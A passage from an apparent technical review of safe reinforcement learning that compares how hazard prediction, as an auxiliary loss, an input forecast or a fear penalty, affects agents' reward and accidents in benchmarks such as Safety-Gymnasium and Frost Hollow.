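The policy's own loss does not train this encoder. The policy receives the encoder's features, plus the raw state in tasks without images, but not the forecast itself. Cen and colleagues train the encoder separately because they observed that also training it on the critic's loss could worsen final performance. The design tests whether features learned from hazard prediction are useful to a policy, but not what happens when hazard and policy gradients conflict in the same encoder.

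All the agents use a Lagrangian method to stay within the cost limit. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and training raises the multiplier λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This pushes every agent towards the same cost, so an encoder with better information about hazards should mainly increase reward.

In an ablation with a cost limit of 10, Cen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation.

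| Version | PointGoal2: reward | PointButton1: reward | PointGoal2: cost | PointButton1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 10.7 ± 2.3 | 10.0 ± 7.8 | 9.8 ± 6.0 |
| No feature prediction | 10.3 ± 2.9 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 9.4 ± 8.5 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| No hazard prediction | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 10.2 ± 5.8 |
| Policy sees no raw state | 5.9 ± 3.3 | 7.3 ± 4.3 | 9.7 ± 0.8 | 9.6 ± 6.3 |

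Hazard prediction raised the reward by 79 per cent on PointGoal2 and 19 per cent on PointButton1, while the cost barely changed. If the reported deviations are across five seeds, the number used in the main experiments, the gain is about 3.5 standard errors on PointGoal2 but only about one on PointButton1. The agents therefore performed their tasks better for a given amount of danger, though the evidence is convincing only on PointGoal2. They did not become safer, since the average cost stayed at the limit. A designer who wanted fewer accidents would have to lower that limit, but could expect to lose less reward by doing so than without hazard prediction.

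Cen and colleagues tested something close to this by training agents on two other tasks under limits from 5 to 40. At the loosest limits, their method did about as well as SALE, which predicts its own next features and has no hazard head. The advantage of hazard prediction grew as the limit tightened. Features that were better in general should also have helped under loose limits, so the pattern suggests that the encoder carries information specifically useful for avoiding costs.

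The choice of hazard label also affected performance. One comparison agent was identical except that its head predicted the discounted cost instead of F. It did nearly as well on easy tasks but fell further behind on tasks where the limit was hard to satisfy.

In three tasks with camera images, where the policy relied entirely on the encoder, both kinds of hazard prediction did well. SPR, which learns from the relation between successive states, exceeded the safety limit in two of the three. CURL, which learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, earned almost no reward and incurred almost no safety cost in CarGoal1, so it would look like the safest agent there if judged by accidents alone.

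### Encoders that separate safe from unsafe observations

A network can also learn about hazards by comparing observations instead of forecasting a number. In Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, an encoder f learns from pairs of observations, o and o′, that carry the labels "safe" or "unsafe". The loss for a pair is

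L_c(o, o′) = ‖f(o) − f(o′)‖²  if the labels match

L_c(o, o′) = max(0, α − ‖f(o) − f(o′)‖²)  if they differ

The upper line pulls observations with the same label together, and the lower line pushes observations with different labels apart until their squared distance reaches the margin α. Doan and colleagues set α to 10, so the pushing stops at a distance of about 3.2.

This loss alone would be a poor way to train a policy's encoder, because it is zero if the encoder maps every safe observation to one point and every unsafe one to another point far enough away. An agent with such an encoder could tell whether it was in danger but not where it was. Doan and colleagues add a second loss that trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the encoder's 50 features, so the features have to retain more than the safety label.

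The experiments use three small grid worlds where the agent has to cross lava to reach a goal. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. A state counts as unsafe if some action could take the agent directly into lava, so an agent next to lava is in an unsafe state only when facing it. The contrastive label therefore covers only hazards one step away.

The agent stores the features of up to 100 unsafe observations. At each step it samples ten of them and measures their average distance from the features of the current observation. If this distance is below 2.5, the agent treats its state as unsafe and turns on an action filter developed by Karimpanal and colleagues in 2020. The filter replaces any action whose safety score is below average for that state. If the filter is always on, it intervenes everywhere, even far from lava, because some action is nearly always below average.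 An agent with this permanent filter stayed near its starting point and never reached the goal. With the distance check, the agent explored the whole grid and, in two of the three worlds, earned more reward than any other agent tested. It entered the lava more often than the agent with the permanent filter, but much less often than agents with no safety mechanism. These results come from three seeds, and the rewards varied widely in two of the worlds.

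The experiment measured safety, but it provides little evidence about the policy's representation because the contrastive loss never trains the policy's own convolutional network. The separate encoder affects behaviour only by determining when the filter applies, and its benefit is that the filter interferes less. Two baselines fed an autoencoder's features to the policy, but those autoencoders learned without the contrastive loss. Adding that loss would have tested directly whether separating safe from unsafe observations helps the policy itself.

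*Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (Yang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses contrastive learning to separate the parts of a state that matter for reward from those that matter for cost. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, which cannot contain every combination of the two parts, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar combination may act unsafely. Separating the two representations is meant to reduce this problem, rather than to make one shared encoder carry more information about hazards.

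### World models that predict cost

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions, usually by predicting a compact internal state instead of full images. The policy takes this state as input and can train on predicted sequences of events as well as real ones. When the model also learns to predict cost, the gradient from that prediction shapes the state that the policy uses.

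SafeDreamer (Huang et al., 2023) extends DreamerV3, a world-model agent, with a head that predicts the cost of each internal state alongside the heads for reward and observation. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on a range of tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, including some with only camera input. According to Doan and colleagues, SafeSLAC (Hogewind et al., 2023) also uses a latent model that predicts cost, and combines it with a safety critic and a safety constraint on the policy.

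Low costs in these agents reflect the whole design, so they do not show on their own that the cost gradient improved the representation. SafeDreamer also uses its predicted costs to choose between imagined plans or to penalise the policy, which could make the agent safer even if the cost gradient had no effect on the representation. A stop-gradient between the cost head and the rest of the model would isolate the gradient's effect, because the agent could still use the predicted costs in both ways. If the agent then had more accidents, the cost gradient would have been improving the representation.

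The effect may be smaller than in an ordinary agent, because a world model that predicts observations accurately already has to represent most visible hazards. A cost head is more likely to matter when the hazard takes up few pixels, since omitting it hardly changes the reconstruction loss. Network size may also reduce the effect. Cen and colleagues point out that model-based agents typically need much larger networks. A larger network has more capacity to represent hazards alongside other information.

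### A robot that predicts its own success

Large robot policies now include similar prediction heads. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that folds clothes. Its policy is built on a vision-language-action model, a network pre-trained on images and text that outputs robot movements. The system won the simulation round of a competition with 62 teams, with a success rate of 79.63 per cent, and came second in the final on physical robots. Predicting a failed fold is much the same problem as predicting a safety hazard, though a failed fold is hardly dangerous, because the network has to recognise early that an episode will end badly.

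One head estimates the probability that the current fold will succeed. Others predict the distances between certain points on the garment, now and 30 frames later. Gradients from all the heads reach the main network. The heads' losses have weights from 0.001 to 0.1, compared with 1 for the loss on the robot's actions. One group of future predictions is used only during training, purely to make the network represent what is about to happen, so it fits the strict definition of an auxiliary task.

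Some of the other predictions also have direct uses. The success estimate determines which recorded actions the policy should copy most, and a sharp fall in it marks the moment when the policy has ruined a promising fold. A related head can be used to choose between candidate movements. Larchenko presents the work as an engineering case study with few ablations and makes no claim about which parts were necessary. The work therefore shows that a successful large policy can include such heads, but not that their gradients contributed to its success.

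The training procedure loads frames with good actions more often, so a head trained on that sample would overestimate how common success is. Larchenko corrects for this by giving each frame a weight that offsets its chance of selection. A hazard head would have the same sampling problem.

The other problem was that the predicted chance of success fell sharply just before the robot succeeded. A successful episode ends at once, whereas one that fails at the last moment can stay in an almost identical position for a long time, so most examples of "nearly done" came from failures. Larchenko gave the last 20 frames of successful episodes 20 times the usual weight in the loss. A collision predictor could have the opposite fault and underestimate the danger close to an obstacle. If crashes end episodes and near misses do not, most of the frames taken there come from near misses.

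### Whether other predictions help as much

Some of the benefit of hazard prediction may not be specific to hazards, because any extra target gives the encoder more to learn from. The right comparison is therefore with an agent that predicts something else.

Auxiliary predictions can improve performance even when they have no connection to the task. Lyle and Rowland's theory favours random targets when reward is scarce, and Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*. Their agents predicted randomly chosen features of future observations, given randomly chosen sequences of actions. On Atari games and in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D tasks, these predictions helped about as much as auxiliary tasks that researchers had designed by hand. When Zheng and colleagues blocked the policy's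 gradient from the encoder, so that only the random predictions trained it, the agent still outperformed one that had trained its whole network on reward. These tests measured task performance and not accidents, but they make it hard to attribute a gain to hazard prediction in particular when the only baseline is an agent with no auxiliary task, an objection that applies to the results for terminal prediction.

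*Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange et al., 2023) compared common auxiliary tasks for agents that receive short lists of measurements instead of images. The tasks helped only in sufficiently complex environments, and learning how the environment changes was more useful than predicting reward. In the ablation by Cen and colleagues, however, hazard prediction was more useful than predicting the next state, even though a cost is the same kind of signal as a reward. Agents trained with hazard prediction alone earned 10.3 on PointGoal2 and 10.5 on PointButton1, compared with 7.1 and 9.0 for agents trained with feature prediction alone. A likely reason is that a cost limit makes hazards part of the objective, while the cost signal is rare and hard to learn from.

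Cen and colleagues also compared several complete methods on PointPush1, where the robot has to push an object. The cost limit was again 10, and each method predicted four steps ahead.

| Auxiliary task | Policy also sees raw state | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict later features | no | −0.6 ± 0.9 | 10.1 ± 13.5 |
| Match each state with its successors | no | 4.9 ± 1.6 | 8.4 ± 8.0 |
| Predict later features (SALE) | yes | 8.6 ± 2.4 | 10.5 ± 7.1 |
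| Predict features and hazard score | yes | 11.6 ± 4.3 | 9.6 ± 6.8 |

The hazard-predicting agent far outperformed the agents in the top two rows, but it had access to the raw state and they did not. Removing that access reduced its reward on PointGoal2 more than removing hazard prediction did, so SALE is the fairer comparison. Hazard prediction's lead over SALE is 3.0, or about 1.4 standard errors if the deviations are across five seeds. It also led when the methods predicted two, six or eight steps ahead, which makes a real but moderate advantage more plausible than a single noisy comparison would.

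There is also some evidence that predictions unrelated to hazards can reduce accidents. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an agent with the same Lagrangian method. In one, the networks that estimate future reward and cost received the raw state and action. In the other, they received features trained, without hazard labels, to capture how the environment changes from one step to the next. The results below are averages over three seeds after a million steps.

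| Task | Raw state: reward | Raw state: cost | Learned features: reward | Learned features: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 | 27.85 | −0.14 | 16.45 |
| PointPush1 | −1.40 | 32.17 | −0.17 | 12.13 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 | 13.00 | −0.03 | 10.90 |

The learned features reduced the cost by 41, 62 and 16 per cent, but the cost varied widely between seeds. On PointGoal1, its standard deviation was 19 for the raw-state agent and 13 for the agent with learned features. Zhou and colleagues describe the table as their "completed positive results" and say they left out failed runs, so the average effect across all their runs may be smaller.

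The rewards are also a problem because all of them are below zero. An agent that regularly completed these tasks would earn a clearly positive reward, as Cen and colleagues' agents did on a task of the same name, so the version with learned features probably made almost no progress towards its goal. An agent that moves less tends to meet fewer hazards, so the lower cost may be poor evidence of how well it would avoid them while completing the tasks.

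A stricter comparison would keep the network, the cost limit and the number of heads the same and change only the predicted event. One agent would predict entering a hazardous area, and another would predict entering a harmless area of the same size that it visits equally often. Both heads would have equally rare labels and would train the encoder to represent positions and movement. Any difference in reward at a given cost, or in cost at a given reward, would then be due to whether the predicted event is hazardous.

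## Experiments in which the policy receives the predicted hazard as an input

In these experiments, a separate network predicts the hazard, and the policy receives the prediction along with the observation. The policy can use the prediction even if the prediction error isn't used to train the policy's encoder. Simulated robots and cars that received such predictions did better at their tasks and usually had fewer accidents during training. The experiments don't show whether predicting the hazard as an auxiliary task would have helped as much.

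### The steps-to-cost network

The fullest test of this arrangement is Mani and colleagues' method, Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (SRPL). Its steps-to-cost network takes the state s and outputs a probability for each possible distance to the next unsafe state, up to a limit called the safety horizon. Mani and colleagues set the horizon at 80 steps for two tasks with a simulated point robot and 40 steps for the others. They group the distances into bins of four steps, so the network outputs 20 probabilities for the longer horizon and 10 for the shorter.

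The labels are assigned after an episode ends, by counting back from each unsafe state. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025), which applies SRPL to recorded traffic, describes the binning step by step. Suppose the horizon is 40 and a car crashes at step 100. The state at step 90 is labelled 10 and goes into the bin for 8 to 11 steps. The state at step 50 is beyond the horizon, so it goes into the last bin, along with every state not followed by a crash. In this version, the last bin also contains states 36 to 39 steps before a crash, so the network cannot distinguish them from safe states.

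Training minimises the average over stored states of

L(ν) = −log S_ν(y | s)

where y is the correct bin, ν stands for the network's parameters, and S_ν(y | s) is the probability that the network gives to that bin. In a small grid world, the best possible output for a cell is simply how often each distance followed in the stored experience. The policy then acts on the extended state

s′ = [s, S_ν(s)]

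When the observations are camera images, the forecast is appended to the encoder's features instead of the raw pixels. In most tasks, the steps-to-cost network and the policy network each have two hidden layers of 64 units.

The store holds experience from recent versions of the policy and discards the oldest episodes when it is full. Using only the current policy's experience would require many more episodes to cover the range of states, including dangerous ones, while keeping everything would fill the store with behaviour the agent abandoned long ago.

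Updating the predictor changes the policy's input, because that input includes the predicted hazard. Mani and colleagues found that this destabilised training with algorithms that update the policy at nearly every step. For those algorithms, they updated the predictor much less often so that the policy could adjust to each version of the predictor before it changed again.

### Perfect hazard information on an island

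Before training a predictor, Mani and colleagues tested whether perfect information about danger would help. They used Island Navigation, the grid world with deadly water described earlier. Each episode used one of four maps with different start, goal and water cells, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one route. Entering the water ended the episode with a penalty, and the agent received a positive reward only at the goal.

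The agents learned with DQN from an image of the whole grid. One also received the true distance from its cell to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. That agent learned to give low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps away. It kept exploring and found the best policy. The agent without the distance gave all cells uniformly low values, which led it to shuttle near the start, as described earlier.

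The distance gave the agent no new information, since the image already showed the water, but it saved the agent from having to use a handful of rewards and penalties to learn how to extract that information from the image. The test shows that hazard information can help when it is in a convenient form. A learned forecast, however, is much less accurate than the distance supplied here, especially early in training, and Caruana and de Sa's experiments show that a noisy extra input can do harm.

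Mani and colleagues attribute the standard agent's failure to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experience, which Nikishin and colleagues described in 2022. An untrained agent fails often, so it learns to expect failure everywhere. It then stops exploring and never collects the experience that would correct its estimates.

Mani and colleagues ran two further experiments relevant to this explanation. In the first, they reset a DQN agent from time to time, which Nikishin and colleagues had proposed so that an agent could learn afresh. The resets caused significantly more failures without significantly improving performance. In the second, they trained a simulated hand to turn a pen without dropping it, under a range of cost limits. Stricter limits led to fewer drops but worse performance, and at a limit of 0.01 the hand did not move at all.

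Overcaution is well documented in these experiments, but its cause is less certain because neither experiment isolates the effect of early penalties. A limit of 0.01 allows one drop per hundred episodes, and an agent that has not yet learned to handle the pen may be able to meet that limit only by keeping still, even if it weights early and late experience equally.

### Results with a learned forecast

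Mani and colleagues then added the learned forecast to four safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to keep each policy update within the cost limit. TRPO-PID uses a Lagrangian method with a controller that adjusts the cost penalty, and CRPO alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost. SauteRL gives the policy the remaining cost budget as an input at each step.

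The table below shows results from five seeds for turning the pen, driving a simulated car through traffic, and PointGoal1, in which the point robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The first number in each cell is without the forecast and the second is with it.

| Algorithm | Pen: return | Pen: drops | Driving: success | Driving: total cost | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: cost per 100 steps |
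|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 0.088 → 0.47 | 2,715 → 1,997 | 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 0.076 → 0.12 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 2.96 → 7.31 | 1.09 → 1.07 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 3.63 → 4.46 | 1.08 → 1.05 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 0.22 → 0.53 | 2,966 → 2,889 | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.58 → 1.51 |

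The forecast helped CPO most. Its driving success rose from about 9 to 47 per cent, it dropped 28 per cent fewer pens, and its return on PointGoal1 rose by 86 per cent. If the reported deviations are across the five seeds, these three gains are between 2.4 and 4.2 standard errors. Many of the other differences are too small to be convincing on their own. For example, CRPO's driving cost fell by 77, with a standard deviation of more than 500. But every comparison in the table favours the forecast, as does every comparison on a fourth task, PointButton1, where the robot must press the correct buttons.

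The agents also did better at their tasks, so they did not reduce their accidents simply by doing less. But the accident figures cover all of training, so they are weak evidence of how safe the finished policies are.

On PointGoal1, the choice of algorithm affected cost much more than the forecast did. TRPO-PID without the forecast had a lower cost than CPO with the forecast, but also a much lower return. With the forecast, TRPO-PID had a higher average return and a lower cost than CPO without it.

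SauteRL's results show that a safety-related input is not enough if it does not warn of danger. Its policy receives the remaining safety budget, which reflects past costs, and SauteRL dropped the most pens and had by far the highest driving cost. Mani and colleagues suggest that in these two tasks the budget does not change until the first violation, so until then it provides no information about how close the danger is.

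They also varied the cost limit or penalty on the pen task and on Ant, a four-legged walking robot. Agents with the forecast generally earned more reward for a given number of failures, and the advantage grew as the settings gave more weight to safety relative to reward. Cen and colleagues found the same pattern when they used hazard prediction to train an encoder.

Results for three walking robots were less uniform. In each comparison, the forecast increased return or reduced falls, but not always both. For example, with the forecast, the Ant robot trained with CRPO fell much less often and earned about the same return, while the one trained with CPO earned a higher return and fell about as often.

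### Why a single risk estimate did not help

Mani and colleagues compared three versions of the forecast as inputs to CPO to find out which of its features mattered. The first was a single number, the probability of reaching an unsafe state under the current policy. The second was the full set of probabilities over distances to an unsafe state, learned only from the current policy's experience. The third was SRPL, which learns the same probabilities from the experience of many recent policies.

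The single number did not improve performance. CPO already has a cost critic, which estimates how much cost the current policy will incur from each state. Mani and colleagues argue that a likelihood of failure under the same policy largely duplicates this estimate. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because CPO uses its critic to compute updates during training, whereas the policy receives the extra input every time it acts.

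The full set of probabilities did help, even when the network learned them from the current policy alone. This suggests that a single risk estimate loses useful information about the distance to danger.

Learning from many recent policies worked better still. Mani and colleagues give two likely reasons: the experience covers more of the environment, and the forecast changes less abruptly when the policy changes. The resulting forecast is only partly independent of any particular policy, because its labels still depend on how those recent policies behaved. Mani and colleagues describe it more strongly, as a property of the state itself, in the way that driving in the wrong lane is dangerous whoever is driving.

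On the driving task, smaller forecast bins led to more successes and lower cost. Extending the horizon helped up to about 50 steps, after which performance levelled off and then declined slightly. Mani and colleagues suspect that the larger number of inputs caused the decline, since the policy has to learn what each one means.

### Reusing the predictor on another task

If the predictor has learned something general about danger, it should still be useful when the task changes. Mani and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on PointButton1 and then using it on PointGoal1. The two tasks normally have different sensor inputs, so the researchers merged the readings into one that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

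A new CPO policy that used the frozen old predictor learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than one with no forecast. A predictor trained from scratch on PointGoal1 led to better final performance than the frozen one, because the two tasks have different hazards. Continuing to train the old predictor on PointGoal1 led to final performance similar to that of training from scratch, but the agent met the cost limit sooner.

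A CPO policy trained on the button task also learned the new task faster than an untrained one. Adding the frozen predictor gave a further large improvement, and fine-tuning the predictor helped even more. The frozen predictor was useful under cost limits other than the one used in its training, as expected, because it forecasts distances rather than the chance of exceeding a particular limit.

The results with a frozen predictor show that the forecast can help even when the predictor is no longer trained alongside the policy. They are weaker evidence that the predictor has learned to predict danger in general, because both tasks use the same simulator and robot, and both contain hazardous areas.

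### Lidar, depth and colour images

Mani and colleagues expected the forecast to matter more when the policy had to learn from images, because hazard information is harder to extract from pixels. They tested CPO on PointGoal1 with three kinds of sensor. Lidar gives a short list of distances, a depth camera gives the distance at every pixel, and an ordinary camera gives colours.

| Sensor | Return without forecast | Return with forecast | Cost per 100 steps without | Cost per 100 steps with | Fall in cost |
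|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 | 7% |
| Depth | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48 | 1.66 ± 0.10 | 13% |
| Colour | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33 | 1.70 ± 0.37 | 15% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the raw costs. Mani and colleagues report much larger reductions of 19.67, 27.47 and 30.01 per cent. Those figures match the fall in the part of the cost above 1.0. A cost of 1.0 is the limit if an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the simulator's default. The figures may be reductions in excess cost, but the published table lists them as changes in the cost rate.

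The forecast raised returns by similar amounts with all three sensors (5.2 with lidar, 5.7 with depth images and 5.6 with colour images), so the returns do not clearly support the claim that it becomes more important with richer sensors. The percentage gains rise steeply only because the agent without the forecast does worse with each richer sensor. The reductions in cost grow from 0.12 with lidar to 0.25 with depth images and 0.30 with colour images, but the reductions with images are only a little more than one standard error, assuming five seeds. The forecast was clearly useful with all three sensors, but how much its value depends on the sensor remains uncertain.

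### The missing comparison with an auxiliary loss

SRPL uses a separate predictor, and Mani and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that used the same labels to train a hazard head on the policy's own encoder. The steps-to-cost network computes its forecast from a state that the policy also receives, so the forecast, like the distances on the island, adds no information that the policy could not in principle compute. The forecast helps because the network learned it from labelled examples, which give more direct information about danger than the reward does. An auxiliary loss could provide the same benefit by training the policy's encoder on those examples.

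The results therefore support the claim that agents behave more safely during training, but they do not show that the policy's own features contain more information about hazards. Those features could even contain less, since the policy can get the information from the forecast instead. Extra network size probably does not explain the gains, because the version with a single risk estimate also added a prediction and brought no improvement.

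An SRPL agent also has to compute a forecast before each action. Keswani and Bhattacharyya measured an average of 52 milliseconds per forecast and considered this minimal. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 70 centimetres in that time.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that SRPL does poorly with delayed hazards. Their example is a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent that has just entered the track cannot avoid the danger, but the forecast treats its position as safe because the danger is many steps away. With a horizon of 80 steps, an inevitable crash 200 steps ahead gets the same label as no crash. A longer horizon would address this but could cause the decline they saw on the driving task. They also note that SRPL ignores degrees of harm.

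### Frost Hollow: a forecast reduced to one bit

An agent may also need a forecast because it lacks the information to make one itself. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, where one program predicts a recurring hazard and sends a signal to another program or to a person.

In the simulated version, an agent moves along a row of seven positions with a sunbeam in the middle. It gains 0.5 units of heat for each step in the sunbeam, and 6 units automatically become one point of reward. From time to time, a cold wind blows for two steps and removes all the agent's heat unless the agent is at either end of the row. The wind has no other penalty. The ends are three steps from the sunbeam, so an agent that waits for the wind to start before leaving the sunbeam will lose its heat.

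The agent observes its position, its heat and whether the wind is blowing, but not how long ago the wind last blew. A second program, the co-agent, observes only the wind. It tracks the time since the last gust and uses it to learn a general value function. In one version, the function predicts the number of steps until the next gust, much like Horde's prediction of the time to an obstacle. In the other, it predicts the discounted amount of future wind. The co-agent sends the agent a 1 instead of a 0 when the prediction crosses a fixed threshold, which is three steps in the first version.

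The agent has to learn what the signal means from its own rewards, because it isn't programmed to retreat when it receives a 1. No gradients pass between the two programs. The agent stores its values in a table with a separate entry for each combination of inputs, so it has no encoder for the prediction to improve.

Pilarski and colleagues ran each combination 30 times, with gusts at fixed, random or gradually drifting intervals. Agents without a co-agent earned no reward. Agents with nearly all the learned co-agents earned reward consistently under all three schedules, and the best matched or nearly matched agents with an oracle, a co-agent that knew exactly when the next gust would come. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the co-agent learned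 good predictions in under 500 steps, or about 50 gusts. The agent took much longer to learn to use them and began to earn reward only after 200 to 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

These experiments show that a prediction can greatly change behaviour without changing any shared representation. But unlike in SRPL, the prediction gives the agent information about time that its other inputs lack. A fairer test of whether the predictor needs to be separate would give the agent its own memory. Pilarski and colleagues discuss this possibility and cite Rafiee and colleagues (2021), whose recurrent networks predicted delayed events accurately over short intervals but not over longer ones. An agent that had to learn to track time might therefore struggle with intervals that a co-agent with a built-in clock can handle.

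### When an accurate warning is useless

An agent in Frost Hollow can earn the maximum reward without avoiding every gust. With a gust every ten steps, the highest possible score is one point for every two gusts. An agent can achieve this by collecting 3 units of heat, sheltering from a gust, and collecting 3 more. Once those 6 units have become a point, it can stay in the sunbeam through the next gust because it has no heat to lose. An agent that always sheltered would be hit by fewer gusts but earn nothing.

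When Pilarski and colleagues lowered the heat needed for a point from 6 units to 4, the warning hurt performance. The eight calm steps between gusts are just long enough to collect 4 units, so the agent can stay in the sunbeam and ignore the wind. Agents without a co-agent learned to do this when the gusts were regular. Agents with the oracle did worse, even though its warnings were perfect. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore a signal takes longer than learning without one.

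An inaccurate forecast could still be useful. One type of co-agent had no clock and received only a constant input and the current state of the wind. The amount of wind it predicted fell as a gust approached, when it should have risen. With a learning rate of 0.1, agents that received its signal did about as well as those with accurate co-agents. The forecast crossed the threshold at useful points in the cycle, and the agent could learn what the signal meant regardless of what the designers had intended.

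This worked only with suitable settings. At a learning rate of 0.01, agents that used the same co-agent's forecast of upcoming wind scored about 30 points per episode when the gusts were regular and almost none when they were irregular. Agents that used the co-agent's countdown forecast scored almost nothing under any gust schedule.

Pilarski and colleagues also tried sending three or five bits instead of one. In this informal test, agents tended to learn more slowly but reach higher final scores. SRPL's choice of bins and horizon involves a similar compromise between a detailed forecast and one that is easy to learn from.

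### A person who receives the forecast

In the virtual-reality version of Frost Hollow, the participant walked in and out of the sunbeam, and the co-agent warned them by making a hand-held controller vibrate. Gusts lasted four seconds and started about 20 seconds apart. Filling the heat gauge took almost 27 seconds in the sunbeam, so the participant had to shelter from at least one gust to earn a point. Distracting sounds made it harder to keep time by counting.

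Because of pandemic restrictions, the only participant was a member of the research team who knew how the co-agents worked. He completed 90 five-minute trials, ten for each combination of gust schedule and co-agent, including trials with no co-agent. He was not told the order of the trials and took no part in the analysis. Butcher and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the results can only suggest how other people might respond.

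The warnings did not significantly improve the participant's score under any schedule. With regular gusts, both co-agents tested significantly reduced his time in the wind without significantly changing his time in the sunbeam. With random gusts, only one co-agent reduced his time in the wind, and he also spent less time in the sunbeam, so he may have been safer mainly because he was more cautious. With drifting intervals, neither co-agent significantly changed his time in the wind.

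The less accurate co-agent was more helpful. Both co-agents tracked the time since the last gust, but one divided it into short, equal intervals and the other into intervals that grew longer. The equal intervals eventually led to more precise forecasts, but the co-agent had to learn a separate value for each interval. With regular gusts, it gave reliable warnings only after the sixth or seventh gust, while the other co-agent did so after the second. Learning quickly mattered more than precision because a trial contained only about 15 gusts. In the simulated version, where agents trained for thousands of episodes, the equal intervals did as well or better.

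When the warnings were late, the participant left the sunbeam before they came and used them to check his own counting. When they were early, he sometimes stayed on after a warning, hoping that his heat gauge would fill before the wind arrived. He earned a point between a warning and a gust 14 times, 13 of them with the co-agent that learned faster. That co-agent usually gave him more time than he needed to reach shelter, and he used some of the extra time to take more risk.

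## Experiments in which the predicted hazard changes the reward or the action

A hazard prediction can also make an agent safer by lowering its reward near danger or by steering it away from risky actions. Neither method requires the policy's encoder to learn from the prediction error, so an auxiliary loss should be compared with both. If a separate predictor and a penalty already prevent most accidents, a hazard head that trains the shared encoder is worth adding only if it prevents more accidents, or prevents as many with fewer resources.

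### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) introduced an early method of this kind to address a problem with DQN agents, which learn from a store of past experience. Once an agent stops crashing, crashes become a vanishingly small share of that store. The network then no longer predicts low values for crashing, and the agent starts crashing again. A larger penalty does not help, because the penalties leave the store along with the crashes.

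Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the fear model, with the same architecture as the agent's network except for the output layer. After each catastrophe, the last few states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model learns to tell the two groups apart from batches drawn half from each buffer, and it keeps its danger examples permanently. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, lowers the target for the agent's value estimate:

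y = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The published formula omits the discount factor.)

The even split makes F overestimate danger. If 1 per cent of all states are dangerous, a state with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous gets a score of 0.5. The split doesn't change the order of states from safest to most dangerous, but it makes the penalty for mildly risky states disproportionately large.

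Lipton and colleagues first tested the method on Adventure Seeker, a game they designed to expose the forgetting problem. The player moves left or right on a hill that rises to the right, and earns more reward the higher it stands. If it goes too far in either direction, it falls off and the episode ends. A plain DQN agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it ended up always moving right. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the plain agent its past catastrophes more often did not help.

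The fear radius was important. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, a short radius worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late for the agent to recover. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate scores, between 0.1 and 0.5, well before then. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20 steps.

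Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the reward in all three. It reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as the plain DQN agent while scoring much more. They suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that trades lives for points.

They prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce the agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the agent's average reward falls by at most λ·ε. With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With the Adventure Seeker setting of λ = 40 and the same ε, the loss could be as high as 0.4 per step, so the guarantee is weak.

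Lipton and colleagues mention that the fear model could share weights with the agent's network, but they treat this as irrelevant to their contribution. Sharing weights would have made the fear model an auxiliary task, and comparing the two versions would have shown whether the encoder benefited.

### Contrastive risk prediction

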